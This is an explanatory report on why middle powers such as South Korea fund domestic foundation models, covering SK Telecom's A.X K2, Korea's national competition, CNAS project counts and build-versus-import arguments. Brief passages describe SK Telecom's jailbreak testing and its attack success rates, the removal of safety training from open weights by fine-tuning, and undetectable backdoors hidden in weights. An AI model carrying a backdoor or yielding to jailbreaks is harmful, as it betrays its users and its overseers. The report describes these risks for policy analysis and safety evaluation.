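# Why middle powers build domestic foundation models, and what this means for AI safety norms

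## Middle powers, domestic models and safety norms: the basic terms

Governments outside the United States and China have begun to pay for artificial intelligence models built or adapted at home, which they usually call "sovereign". *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists 184 state-backed AI projects. About a third are for models, and most of the rest are for computing infrastructure. Many of the sponsors are middle powers, which are states that host no developer of the most capable AI but have influence as customers, funders or rule-makers.

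South Korea is one of them. In July 2026 the mobile operator SK Telecom released A.X K2, a language model that anyone can download. The Ministry of Science and ICT supported the work, and the company's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as part of a national effort to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary systems". The model does well at mathematics and Korean but is far behind the best models on sale. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) reports that A.X K2 scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) gives 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus and 61 for OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Korea's target was 95 percent of the leaders' performance, which Money Today puts at more than 57 points. The startup Motif Technologies had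 the highest score in the Korean competition, 47, but the ministry eliminated it because experts and users rated its model below the other three.

Korea is paying for a national model weaker than those its ministries could rent. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University quoted in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), expects Korean companies and public bodies to pass over the national model once Korea has a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time. By the same logic, they could already choose an American model instead. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, offers a partial justification in a Korean-language report for iNews24 (Ahn, 2026). Speaking of a larger project due to start in 2027, he called it unrealistic to compete as equals with American companies. He thinks Korea can come close to China's best open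 models, and he describes such a model as a national security asset.

SK Telecom tested A.X K2 with 224 hostile Korean prompts, many of them jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. The attacks worked 12.1 percent of the time, and 33.9 percent when the model reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers, so the test itself relied on an American product. A.X K2 came first overall in the ministry's own evaluation, where eight areas, including reliability, safety and social safety, together counted for 15 of the 100 points. SK Telecom's figures measure how often attacks succeed. They do not measure how much damage the model's help could do, which is the main concern of the leading laboratories' safety policies.

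### How developers make and adapt a model

A.X K2 is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Training starts from a network whose parameters, or weights, are random numbers. The developer feeds it text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, uses 33 billion of them for each token, and was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens.

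Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. Engineers commonly estimate it at six operations per active parameter per token, which for A.X K2 gives 6 × 33 billion × 8.5 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10²⁴. Several laws set thresholds for training compute, and A.X K2 falls below both the European Union's (10²⁵) and California's (10²⁶). But training compute is a crude proxy for ability. A.X K2 beats the previous model, A.X K1, almost everywhere, even though A.X K1 took more compute by this estimate, having the same number of active parameters and learning from about 10 trillion tokens.

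The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as example answers to questions, so that it follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests. SK Telecom used about nine million examples at this stage, a little under 1 percent of them on safety. When a developer starts with somebody else's finished model, that model is called the base model.

Whether others can do this depends mostly on open weights. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable machines can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take back the copies. This helps governments that fear losing access, but it also helps anyone who wants to fine-tune the safety training away, a risk that Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) list in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments. The guide adds that most models sold as "open source" are only open-weight,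 with some of the training process or data still hidden. *Typhoon-S* (2026), a paper on adapting models for Thai, makes the same distinction by putting fully open models in a separate category.

### Which states count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models there. Others had reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped wealth as a criterion because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties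 on AI providers in the sample. Chatham House, the British policy institute, defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but aim to influence AI, which seems too loose a definition to exclude many governments.

Under the narrower definition, Schwab and colleagues exclude a country if any developer headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a model at or above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. France and Canada are awkward cases because each has a company that trains and releases its own foundation models, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. Outside estimates put both companies' compute below the threshold, so both countries stay in the group, though either would leave if its company trained a large enough model.

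Britain is harder to classify. Schwab and colleagues count it as a middle power, but Google DeepMind, one of the leading frontier developers, has its head office in London. The classification works only if the laboratory counts as part of its Californian parent. There is a case for this, because ownership gives American authorities power over the company that Britain lacks, but British regulators can at least reach the people who build the models, which ministers in Seoul cannot do with Anthropic.

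South Korea might not welcome the label "middle power". Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that Ryu described the country in August as one of the world's "three leading AI powers".

### Degrees of independence

A government that rents access to a foreign model over the internet has very little control. Its data leave the country, and the supplier decides when the model changes and who may use it. Lu and colleagues arrange the alternatives as a ladder, with each step giving more control at a higher cost.

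Training from scratch gives a state the most control because it can choose the data, the design, the values it wants the model to express and the terms of release. The Korean programme enforced this approach. Its rules require domestic work from design through to pre-training, the long first stage of training on broad data, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. In January 2026 the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud, one of the country's best-known developers, for using a component from the Chinese model Qwen without retraining it. The Asia Business Daily reported that teams could use open-source parts but had to reset the weights and train them again on their own data.

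A.X K2 met that standard but still relied heavily on foreign resources. Its English web text came mainly from a collection released by the American company Nvidia, stronger open models helped generate some of its synthetic training data, and the training ran on 512 Nvidia chips for about 70 days. More funding does not remove the dependence on foreign chips. Korea's next project, which aims for technological independence, has 4.7 trillion won of state investment. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of this, more than four-fifths, will be spent on 10,000 Nvidia processors.

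Lower quality is another drawback of building from scratch. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that all the from-scratch models it tracks lag far behind the frontier. Some are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, Switzerland's from-scratch model, to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model does this better than Llama Scout, from the American company Meta.

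Further training of a foreign base model is cheaper than training one from scratch. The developer takes open weights and continues pre-training on large amounts of national text, so that the model learns the country's language and facts about it. The state then controls the new weights, the added data and the deployment, but not what the base model had already learned, which it often cannot find out. It must also respect the original licence, and it cannot control whether the foreign developer will publish a better base model next year. *Typhoon-S* reports that such models often know their region well but are worse than the leading models at following instructions and using tools.

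*Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting open models for sovereign use, is more hopeful. It argues that returns now diminish fastest in pre-training, so sovereignty depends on the skill to adapt a model deeply and no longer on the capital to train one from scratch. The paper recommends its own adaptation method, which is probably a reason to discount its argument somewhat. It concedes that the dependence on accelerator chips remains.

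Light fine-tuning changes the model less. The developer trains it on a modest set of examples, or freezes the base model and trains a small add-on (LoRA). This can set a tone, teach a specialist task or improve performance in a neglected language, and the state controls those things and where the model runs. The fine-tuned model inherits nearly everything else from the base model, including most of its knowledge and perhaps its blind spots. CNAS finds that most countries with model projects fine-tune open-weight models, most often Meta's Llama.

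Jupiter-N, a model for sovereign use with added Welsh-language support, is built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers chose this base because its training data are public as well as its weights, so an institution can audit it. They also had to guard against "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones.

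Hosting a foreign model on domestic machines does not change the model, but it lets the state control where its data go, who may log in and, usually, when the version changes. The foreign developer cannot switch off a local copy if the weights are open. With a proprietary model, that depends on the contract, and the supplier may keep considerable control through the licence. The machines may also depend on foreign companies. CNAS, for example, lists an Abu Dhabi "sovereign AI cloud" that Oracle runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. An unaltered foreign model is not a domestic model in any useful sense, though governments often describe such arrangements as sovereign.

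These dependences differ in how quickly a cutoff does harm. If a supplier stops selling, a state can keep using the chips and model weights it already has, falling behind over some years, whereas rented access can end the same day.

Most analysts therefore treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "partial sovereignty", and Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) describes a spectrum of strategies. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) scores a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), computing infrastructure (C), control over models (M) and fit with local norms, then adds up the scores using weights that reflect the government's priorities. Its formula for control over models is M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC, capped at 1, where x is spending on models, a is how well the country turns money into capacity, and θ is how much data and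 computing reinforce each other. The last term is sensible, because data adds nothing to it without computing infrastructure. But even when C is zero, a large enough x brings M arbitrarily close to 1, although no country can train a model without computers.

### Safety norms and motives

Three layers of safety norms have developed around the leading laboratories. Companies have made commitments, such as those at the Seoul summit in 2024, to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Public testing bodies, often known as AI safety institutes, ask developers for access so that government staff can test models. Laws, where they apply to developers at all, can require them to assess severe risks and report serious incidents, with penalties for failing to do so.

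How much these norms matter to a government that sponsors a model may depend on why it wants the model. Four motives come up repeatedly. Autonomy is the wish to keep working if a foreign supplier withdraws. Control of public narrative is the wish to shape a model's answers to citizens about their country, its history and its politics. Procurement means having a domestic supplier for ministries and armed forces, and keeping the money in the country. Prestige is the wish to be seen as a country that can build such a model.

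The motives for building domestic models overlap, and the literature classifies them differently. CNAS lists security, the economy, culture and autonomy, while CSET lists national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power. SK Telecom's A.X K2 would fit nearly any of these categories. The company says it wants to reduce reliance on foreigners and build a model that understands Korean culture, which is a mild form of the narrative motive. It has also worked with the defence ministry to make versions of A.X K1 for the army, navy, air force and marines. Ryu supplied the prestige motive. A defence ministry may order a Korean model because it fears losing access to foreign ones or because it wants a Korean supplier to prosper, and the contract would look much the same in either case.

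## The arguments for building, buying or sharing a model

### The fallback argument

A government can defend a domestic model that is worse than the ones it could rent by treating it as insurance. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, makes this case at length. The taskforce decided against paying for a "BritGPT". The author still has sympathy for that decision, but wanted to see how strong the opposite case could be. It goes roughly like this:

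1. Middle powers need models close to the best in fields where a small lead is decisive, such as national security and some winner-take-most markets.
2. American companies, or their government, can withhold closed models, and middle powers cannot force them to sell.
3. Open-weight models are not a dependable substitute. Developers may stop releasing them, China makes many of the best, and American companies keep their open models weaker than their closed ones.
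4. So a middle power should build its own model as an "always-on fallback", while still putting access to American models first.

The second premise is the easiest to support. Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict some models, including ones with strong cyber or biological skills, to selected customers. Access has also become a diplomatic tool. The essay cites reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Japanese government on a trip there that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model. It does not mention the June 2026 cutoff of Anthropic's models, which is a better example than any it gives. *Dependence Day?*, a paper on the cutoff by France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, suggests that AI may be turning from a cheap commodity into a scarce resource that a few actors control.

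The third premise is shakier. Good open models were still appearing in mid-2026, even though Meta had kept its Muse Spark model closed, partly because it had triggered internal safety thresholds, and Alibaba had released its two latest Qwen models without weights. Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, put the Chinese open model GLM 5.2 five or six months behind the strongest models anyone had released. If developers stopped releasing open models, governments would still have the copies they had already downloaded. A domestic model therefore has to outperform the best open model the government already has.

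The remaining argument rests mostly on distrust of China. *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that a developer could hide a backdoor in a model's weights and that nobody has a reliable way to find one. This is a serious worry for a defence ministry, but probably a smaller one for an office that translates forms.

The essay's historical example is South Korea's steel industry. In 1969 the World Bank advised the country against building one, since it had no iron ore and Japan's mills were nearby. Korea built the POSCO works anyway, and by 1985 POSCO was producing steel more cheaply than Japan's Nippon Steel. This shows that a country can create an advantage it did not start with. But it is one success, picked in hindsight, and the best AI models improve far faster than steel mills did.

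The first premise is also in tension with the conclusion. If small differences in capability are decisive in certain fields, a fallback that is behind by design will not help much in them. The essay's best answer is that a tolerable alternative helps a country bargain, because the country can refuse a bad price even if it never uses the alternative.

### The case for importing

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that middle powers need the best models but thinks they should import them. He argues that they lack the capital, energy, chips and talent to build their own, and that the most ambitious projects outside the United States and China would at best match the American capacity of a year earlier.

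He thinks a second-rate national developer can do real harm because it fails slowly. A government that has invested a few hundred million in one will hear that things are going well and wait another year before trying anything else. It will also be tempted to protect its investment by making public bodies and companies use the product. He gives the example of French civil servants, who he says start meetings by struggling with a domestic substitute for Zoom and then switch to the phone.

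Leicht identifies three risks for an importer: the seller may raise prices, ration supply when computing power is short, or cut the buyer off. Being able to switch suppliers deals with price rises. Spreading demand across data centres in several countries helps with rationing, though nobody can stockpile AI capability as they would oil. To prepare for a cutoff, he recommends secure domestic data centres for national-security work and a developer somewhat behind the frontier in at least one dependable ally. Mistral could be that developer for Europe.

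So Leicht wants a fallback too. He differs from *Against Comparative Advantage* mainly on who should own it and how much to spend.

His main proposal is to trade computing power for access to models. A country lets an American laboratory build data centres there quickly, and the laboratory promises customers in that country the same models that American customers get. He suggested to 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, that a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would be a good basis for a deal. He would rather sign with companies than with the US government, which brought food standards into its technology talks with Britain. Companies that signed such deals would have a reason to lobby for their foreign customers.

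He concedes that no existing deal contains such a promise. He calls the June cutoff a "red herring" for his proposal because equal treatment does not help if a model disappears from every market. That dismissal seems too quick. The American order targeted foreign nationals, and American customers lost access only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart.

Leicht's reply to the fallback argument is stronger. A "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders, costs nearly as much as a leading laboratory and has little to sell if it works independently. If it copies the leaders, it needs them to keep their models available. Either way, if a gap of a few months endangers a country, only a frontier model would remove the danger. Leicht is "not sold" on a joint attempt by democracies to build one. His "educated guesses" are that it would take $500 billion over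 four years and about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, and that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion.

This weakens the case for a domestic model as a fallback for competing at the frontier, but not as a way to keep a tax office or hospital running when a supplier withdraws. A mediocre model may be good enough for that, but so may an open model that the government has already downloaded.

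According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the choice of strategy depends on whether frontier models pull further ahead or open models and fast followers keep up. Training a national model from scratch looks like a poor choice in both cases. If frontier models pull ahead, the national model is too weak to compete, and if open models keep up, the country can use those instead. A national model is worth its cost mainly when a laboratory with a fraction of the frontier developers' funding can still stay close to them, and open releases have stopped or the country cannot trust them.

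### Criteria for buying or building

Lu and colleagues ask governments to weigh seven things: sovereignty, security, cost, economic development, domestic resources, fit with national language and law, and how costs and capabilities will change. They do not recommend one option for every government. A government can also choose differently for different uses, buying a model for routine work and building one for sensitive work.

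Published training costs can understate the full cost of building a model. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model. The research group Epoch AI, which the guide cites, estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final run. That would put V3's computing cost at roughly $7 million to $22 million, with staff and data extra. Buying a model is cheap at first, but the bill grows with use and the vendor can change the price.

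Language is a better reason to build, at least for languages such as Khmer and Lao that commercial models serve badly, but it is a weak reason where the large companies already do well. A local product can still be bad. New York City spent more than $600,000 on its own legal chatbot and shut it down after it gave unreliable advice. A government model also has to win users from the three American companies that hold 88 percent of the enterprise market for access to language models.

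The guide's most useful point is that a country that waits to train models may find it harder to start later, even if computing gets cheaper, because the skill comes from practice. To keep the option of building, a government can buy a model now while training a modest one of its own as a pilot. It can also decide in advance which events, such as a change in a vendor's policy, should make it reconsider.

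Some of the authors led the Singaporean model SEA-LION and Switzerland's Apertus, so they are not neutral about building. Their accounts are still informative, because the fear of a cutoff is not prominent in either. Singapore mainly wanted in-house expertise and was less concerned about sending sensitive data to outside services. It trained the first version from scratch partly because the licence on Meta's original LLaMA ruled out commercial use. Once better licences appeared, the team switched to adapting open models. It later cut its largest model from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because users in the region could not afford to run the bigger one. A new public supercomputer with 11,000 Nvidia processors prompted the Swiss project, though the team also wanted control and hoped to show that a public body could train a model responsibly.

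### Sharing the cost

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four strategies, two of which need no domestic model. A country can specialise in something others cannot do without, as the Netherlands has with ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Or it can align with a superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did when it gave up hopes of full independence in exchange for American models and investment. Aligning is quick, but it leaves the country exposed if the superpower's priorities change.

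The third strategy is to hedge. Japan uses American chips, cloud services and frontier models while funding Japanese-language models for government services. Chatham House advises hedgers to build independence only in areas such as defence and essential infrastructure, and to line up replacement suppliers before they need them. Hedging takes a lot of expertise, and a country that buys from every supplier may make them all suspicious.

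The fourth argument is for sharing a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a joint frontier project, citing CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes a more modest proposal, in which countries would pool large training runs, computing and testing, and each would build its own applications on the result. Brookings also warns that cheap Chinese open models weaken the commercial case for another general-purpose model, and that a coalition should not duplicate one "for symbolic reasons".

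Politics is probably a bigger obstacle to a joint laboratory than engineering. Leicht expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay out at first, because they still value their separate relationships with Washington. According to Brookings, the State Department drafted a letter telling countries in American-led AI initiatives not to join "duplicative" ones, though the letter may never have been sent.

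The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that middle powers first pool their control over chipmaking equipment, memory and energy to bargain together for access to American models. If that failed, the same coalition could build a laboratory. The blogger admits that ASML has given the Netherlands almost no leverage by itself, since the United States can retaliate over security, finance or trade. A group might withstand more retaliation, and trying this approach would cost far less than $500 billion.

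### A formal trade-off between sovereignty and openness

All these options involve some reliance on foreigners, and Singh and Sengupta try to work out how much is best. They add a variable for openness, O, to their sovereignty score, S. It runs from 0 for a closed country to 1 for one fully tied into foreign clouds, models and research. The government chooses its spending and its openness to maximise

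W = αS + (1 − α)g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty. The middle term is the benefit of openness, which grows more slowly as O rises, with g and k setting its size and shape. The last term is the cost of exposure, where p is the cost of each unit of openness and λ is how much the government minds risk. Setting the derivative with respect to O to zero gives the best level:

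O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.

With the invented values α = 0.6, g = 1, k = 4, λ = 1 and p = 0.5, the best level of openness is O* = 0.4/0.5 − 0.25 = 0.55, so the country should be fairly open. If a cutoff frightens the government and λ doubles to 2, the best level drops to 0.4/1 − 0.25 = 0.15. If the government instead comes to care more about sovereignty, so that α rises to 0.8 while λ stays at 1, the best level is also 0.2/0.5 − 0.25 = 0.15. Someone who saw only the drop in openness could not tell which change had caused it.

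Spending on models raises S but does not appear in the formula for O*, so owning a model makes no difference to how open the country should be. The fallback argument implies that it should matter, because a cutoff does less damage to a country with an alternative. Letting p fall when a country has a fallback would fix this. If the fallback cut p from 0.5 to 0.4, the frightened government's best level would rise from 0.15 to 0.4/0.8 − 0.25 = 0.25. A domestic model would then let a country import more, which is roughly the purpose both Leicht and *Against Comparative Advantage* give for a fallback.

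### Do vendors create the demand?

Some critics suspect that governments want sovereign AI partly because companies keep telling them they need it. In November 2023 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience that every country needed to build its own. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) calls Nvidia a primary driver and beneficiary of the idea. It cites a reported figure of about $30 billion for Nvidia's revenue from sovereign AI, or 14 percent of the company's total, and counts 25 countries where Nvidia has led or supported what the company calls "AI factories". The paper finds it paradoxical that products promising ownership tie buyers more closely to American suppliers.

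In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare Nvidia with twentieth-century oil companies. Aramco, then American-owned, presented its Saudi business as a partnership in modernising the nation, and hired historians and political scientists to help tell that story. Western oil companies trained local workers to run their machinery but kept most engineering and research elsewhere, so producing countries still needed foreign experts after they nationalised the industry. Yew and colleagues see a similar pattern in Nvidia's training of more than 100,000 developers in India. They also note that production use of NeMo, Nvidia's open-source software for building models, requires a licence that costs at least $4,500 per chip per year. They suggest that governments measure how much of what their people learn would carry over to another vendor's tools.

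Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to buy a resource and Nvidia comes to sell one. Their evidence on Nvidia is mostly the company's own publicity, which shows how it sells but not whether it changed any minister's mind. The two cases in Lu and colleagues' guide give mixed evidence of Nvidia's influence. Singapore decided to build in late 2022, about a year before Huang's speech. Switzerland had the Nvidia machine first and then looked for something ambitious to do with it.

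Nvidia's profits do not show that the fear of dependence is mistaken. Meinhardt and colleagues accept that the products meet real needs, such as giving local developers their first access to advanced processors. (Their institute discloses funding from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, though the brief is critical of these companies.) The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge says that the United States openly uses its control of key global infrastructure to punish those who do not comply, and the June cutoff showed that models can be used this way too.

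The vendor argument is more convincing about the remedy. Buying American chips leaves a government exposed to American control. Brookings gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese project that plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

### What each motive predicts

Officials can give any of these arguments in public, so their actions are better evidence of why they want a model. Each of the four motives suggests how a government will design and use the model.

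| Motive | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Training from scratch and domestic hosting, with plans for a cutoff | A "sovereign" model that runs only on a foreign company's cloud |
| Control of public narrative | Political filtering and official training data | Political answers no different from those of the foreign base model |
| Procurement | National champions and captive public buyers | Ministries free to choose a better foreign product |
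| Prestige | Publicity about rankings, parameter counts and national branding | A small, quiet release that does one job well |

For the narrative motive, Yew and colleagues trace some Korean interest in domestic models to GPT-4 output that described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and Korea. Seoul does not accept that there is a dispute. For the prestige motive, Brookings reports that Korea's science ministry tracks how many Korean models are on Epoch AI's list of notable models. By the ministry's count, Korea had eight in 2025, against 59 for the United States and 35 for China. Prestige does not easily explain Singapore's decision to shrink SEA-LION. The captive-buyer explanation does not fit Singapore or Switzerland either, because neither requires its agencies to use the national model for everything.

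Training a model from scratch is consistent with wanting autonomy, but at least as consistent with wanting prestige, because adapting an open model and running it on domestic machines already protects a country from a sudden cutoff. Training its own weights also protects the country against a hidden backdoor or a future shortage of base models, and lets it call the model its own. A government that cares mainly about autonomy should worry at least as much about chips and hosting as about where the weights came from.

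Domestic hosting can serve autonomy by keeping the service running, narrative control by letting the state set the filters, and procurement by giving local data centres work. A government that uses official data in a model may want to steer its political answers, or may only want it to know the country's tax code. To tell which, researchers can ask the model political questions and compare its answers with those of the base model or a foreign rival.

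A contract with a domestic developer is consistent with both the autonomy and procurement arguments, but how the government uses the model afterwards can help distinguish them. A government that fears losing access to foreign models would probably keep using better foreign models while they are available and hold the domestic one in reserve. One that wants to support local industry is more likely to make its agencies use the domestic model even when it is worse. Rankings can also serve procurement, because a ministry choosing which company to fund needs some way to compare them. Rankings are better evidence of a prestige motive when officials advertise a high score for a model that hardly anyone uses.

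## What governments have funded: project counts and national programmes

### How CNAS counts projects

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is the broadest public count of the AI projects that governments have funded. Under its method note, a project must meet three conditions to be included. First, the government must have made a formal commitment, such as a law, a contract or a grant agreement, and contributed something of value, such as money, land, a tax credit or time on a public supercomputer. Second, the project must explicitly aim to serve national security, the economy or the national culture. Third, where the government publishes its budget, its contribution must be at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or a data set.

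CNAS set low funding minimums because higher ones would make poor countries look unambitious. Many governments publish no budget. For those, the researchers look for documentation that public money or computing reaches the project, then judge from the hardware or the size of the model whether the support is substantial. CNAS admits that this holds open and secretive governments to different standards.

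Under these rules, CNAS found one project in January 2023 and 184 by June 2026, in 67 countries and the European Union. Governments started 41 of them in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous half-year but more than in all of 2024. Most of these countries have only a few projects, and 40 percent have just one. Ten countries have nearly 40 percent of the total, led by India with 11. The ten countries new to the count in 2026, including Ghana, Nepal, Paraguay and Papua New Guinea, are all lower- or middle-income economies.

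Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of the projects, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. Infrastructure's share of new projects rose from 62 percent in late 2025 to 80 percent in early 2026. Governments might favour infrastructure because they fear losing access to foreign models, since a domestic data centre can run whatever model is available. They may also want construction jobs, or have been persuaded by Nvidia, whose chips are in 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

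The money is much more geographically concentrated than the projects are. CNAS finds that the Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 percent of all disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These totals are a better guide to ambition than to spending because they mix announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, which governments rarely separate. The project counts ignore size, so the Oracle cloud in Abu Dhabi, with a budget of $3.54 billion, counts the same as a computing project at the University of Cape Town with a grant of about $4.2 million.

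### Foreign partners and base models

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or about half of all such projects, involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 percent since CNAS first published the index in April.

Some of this apparent move towards independence may come from how CNAS fills in the entries. Under its rules, a hardware maker counts as a partner if the project depends on the maker's technology. But the entry for SK Telecom's A.X K1 lists eleven partners, all Korean, even though it also says the model was trained on Nvidia chips. If other entries also leave out foreign hardware makers, the data overstate the share of projects without foreign partners.

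Only 25 of about 63 model projects disclose a base model. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of those 25, ahead of France's Mistral, Google's models and Alibaba's Qwen. Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index, also counted 14 uses of Llama in its January data (*Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 2026), so Llama seems to have gained little or nothing in the following half-year. Its lead comes from older projects. Mistral had stalled too, with no new state-backed model in the index built on it since Poland's PLLuM in February 2025. Qwen was growing slowly, from one project before 2025 to one more each quarter that year.

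CNAS gives two figures for models trained from scratch, and they seem to conflict. The index page has 21 such projects in June 2026, which is a third of the 63. CNAS's August commentary puts them at "about 40 percent of all model projects" and calls this a new high. The January data show how much the answer depends on what one counts:

| Data | From-scratch projects | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
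| January 2026 | 17 that only train from scratch | All 50 model projects | 34% |
| January 2026 | 17 that only train from scratch | The 40 that disclose their method | 43% |
| January 2026 | 21, adding four that also adapt a base model | All 50 model projects | 42% |
| June 2026 | 21 | About 63 model projects | 33% |
| June 2026 | Not given | Not given | About 40% |

The June figures are consistent if CNAS excluded the four mixed projects from its count of 21 but included them in the percentage, since 25 of 63 is 40 percent. They are also roughly consistent if CNAS divided 21 by only the number of projects that disclose their method. A third is the safer figure for the share of projects that rely only on training from scratch. That share has barely changed since January, though the number of such projects has more than doubled since the end of 2024.

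CNAS says that countries train models from scratch because they worry about being cut off from foreign AI. That may be true of many, but the teams behind Singapore's SEA-LION and Switzerland's Apertus have given other reasons. About two-thirds of the domestic models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, making them less than a fortieth of the size of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

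Governments seldom keep these models to themselves. Of the 50 in the January data, Chavez found that 37 had open weights and another six had a promise of them. Of the 37 released, 26 had permissive licences and 11 had restrictions such as a ban on commercial use. Only three models were clearly closed: a Brazilian model at its launch, an Omani one for internal government use and a Vietnamese pilot for public administration. Some models are open because developers who adapt a base model generally release their version under the same licence, but developers who train from scratch publish their weights too. Publishing weights makes more sense for a government that wants local companies to build on the model or foreigners to notice it than for one that wants a secret strategic asset.

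### What the index misses

CNAS works from public documents and drops projects with weak evidence, so its index cannot include secret military work. It does include some publicly disclosed defence projects, such as a French AI programme and a Ukrainian data platform. Armed forces probably have the strongest reasons to fear dependence on foreign suppliers, so the index likely has the least coverage of the projects most motivated by autonomy.

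CNAS also excludes models that companies such as Mistral or Cohere train with their own money, however much the French or Canadian government relies on them. Nor does it count contracts in which a ministry mainly buys a commercial AI service, even one that the supplier has fine-tuned for the ministry. This is reasonable for an index of domestic capability, but it leaves out governments that considered the same problem and chose to buy a service, and explaining why some governments build models and others do not requires data on both groups.

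The second condition for inclusion causes a subtler problem, because it guarantees that all 184 projects have a strategic justification. CNAS includes a project only if its sponsor has tied it to security, the economy or culture, and records a quotation to show this. Prestige is not one of the qualifying reasons, and few ministers would give it as theirs anyway. A programme where officials had to choose between models and publish their reasons can show more about what a government values.

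### Korea's competition and the exclusion of Naver

South Korea launched its competition in June 2025, and that August the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. Kakao, KT and Motif Technologies were among those that lost. According to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*, the ministry gave credit for building models in-house and for plans to open them to others. It offered the winners chips, data and support for hiring, and planned to eliminate one team every six months.

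SK Telecom used its own chips in the first round. It released A.X K1 in December 2025. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token, because it is a "mixture of experts", a network that sends each token through only a few of its 192 specialised parts, plus one that is always on. CNAS reports that the company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens of web text, code, books, Korean documents and synthetic data. Training took about 73 days on Nvidia H200 chips, starting with 1,024 and ending with 1,536. By the usual estimate, it used about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the European Union's threshold.

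Anyone may use, alter and redistribute A.X K1, including commercially. SK Telecom says in *SKT Consortium Advances to Phase 2 of Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project* that, in its own comparison, A.X K1 matched or beat the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 on one mathematics test and one coding test.

LG won the first round in January 2026 with its model K-EXAONE. The ministry eliminated two teams, NC AI and Naver Cloud, instead of one. It disqualified Naver Cloud, the AI unit of Korea's main search company, over a borrowed component.

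The component was a set of encoders, which turn video or sound into numbers that the rest of the network can process. Naver had left their weights frozen, meaning it did not train them further, and said so in its technical report. In a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), officials agreed that developers often use outside encoders but objected to Naver using the weights unchanged.

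Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system. The ministry answered that the evaluation had already finished by then. Officials also said that Naver had never asked about encoders in advance, and promised more detailed rules that would score teams on how much of the training they do themselves. SK Telecom's A.X K1 handled only text and had no such component, so it never faced the issue over which Naver lost its place.

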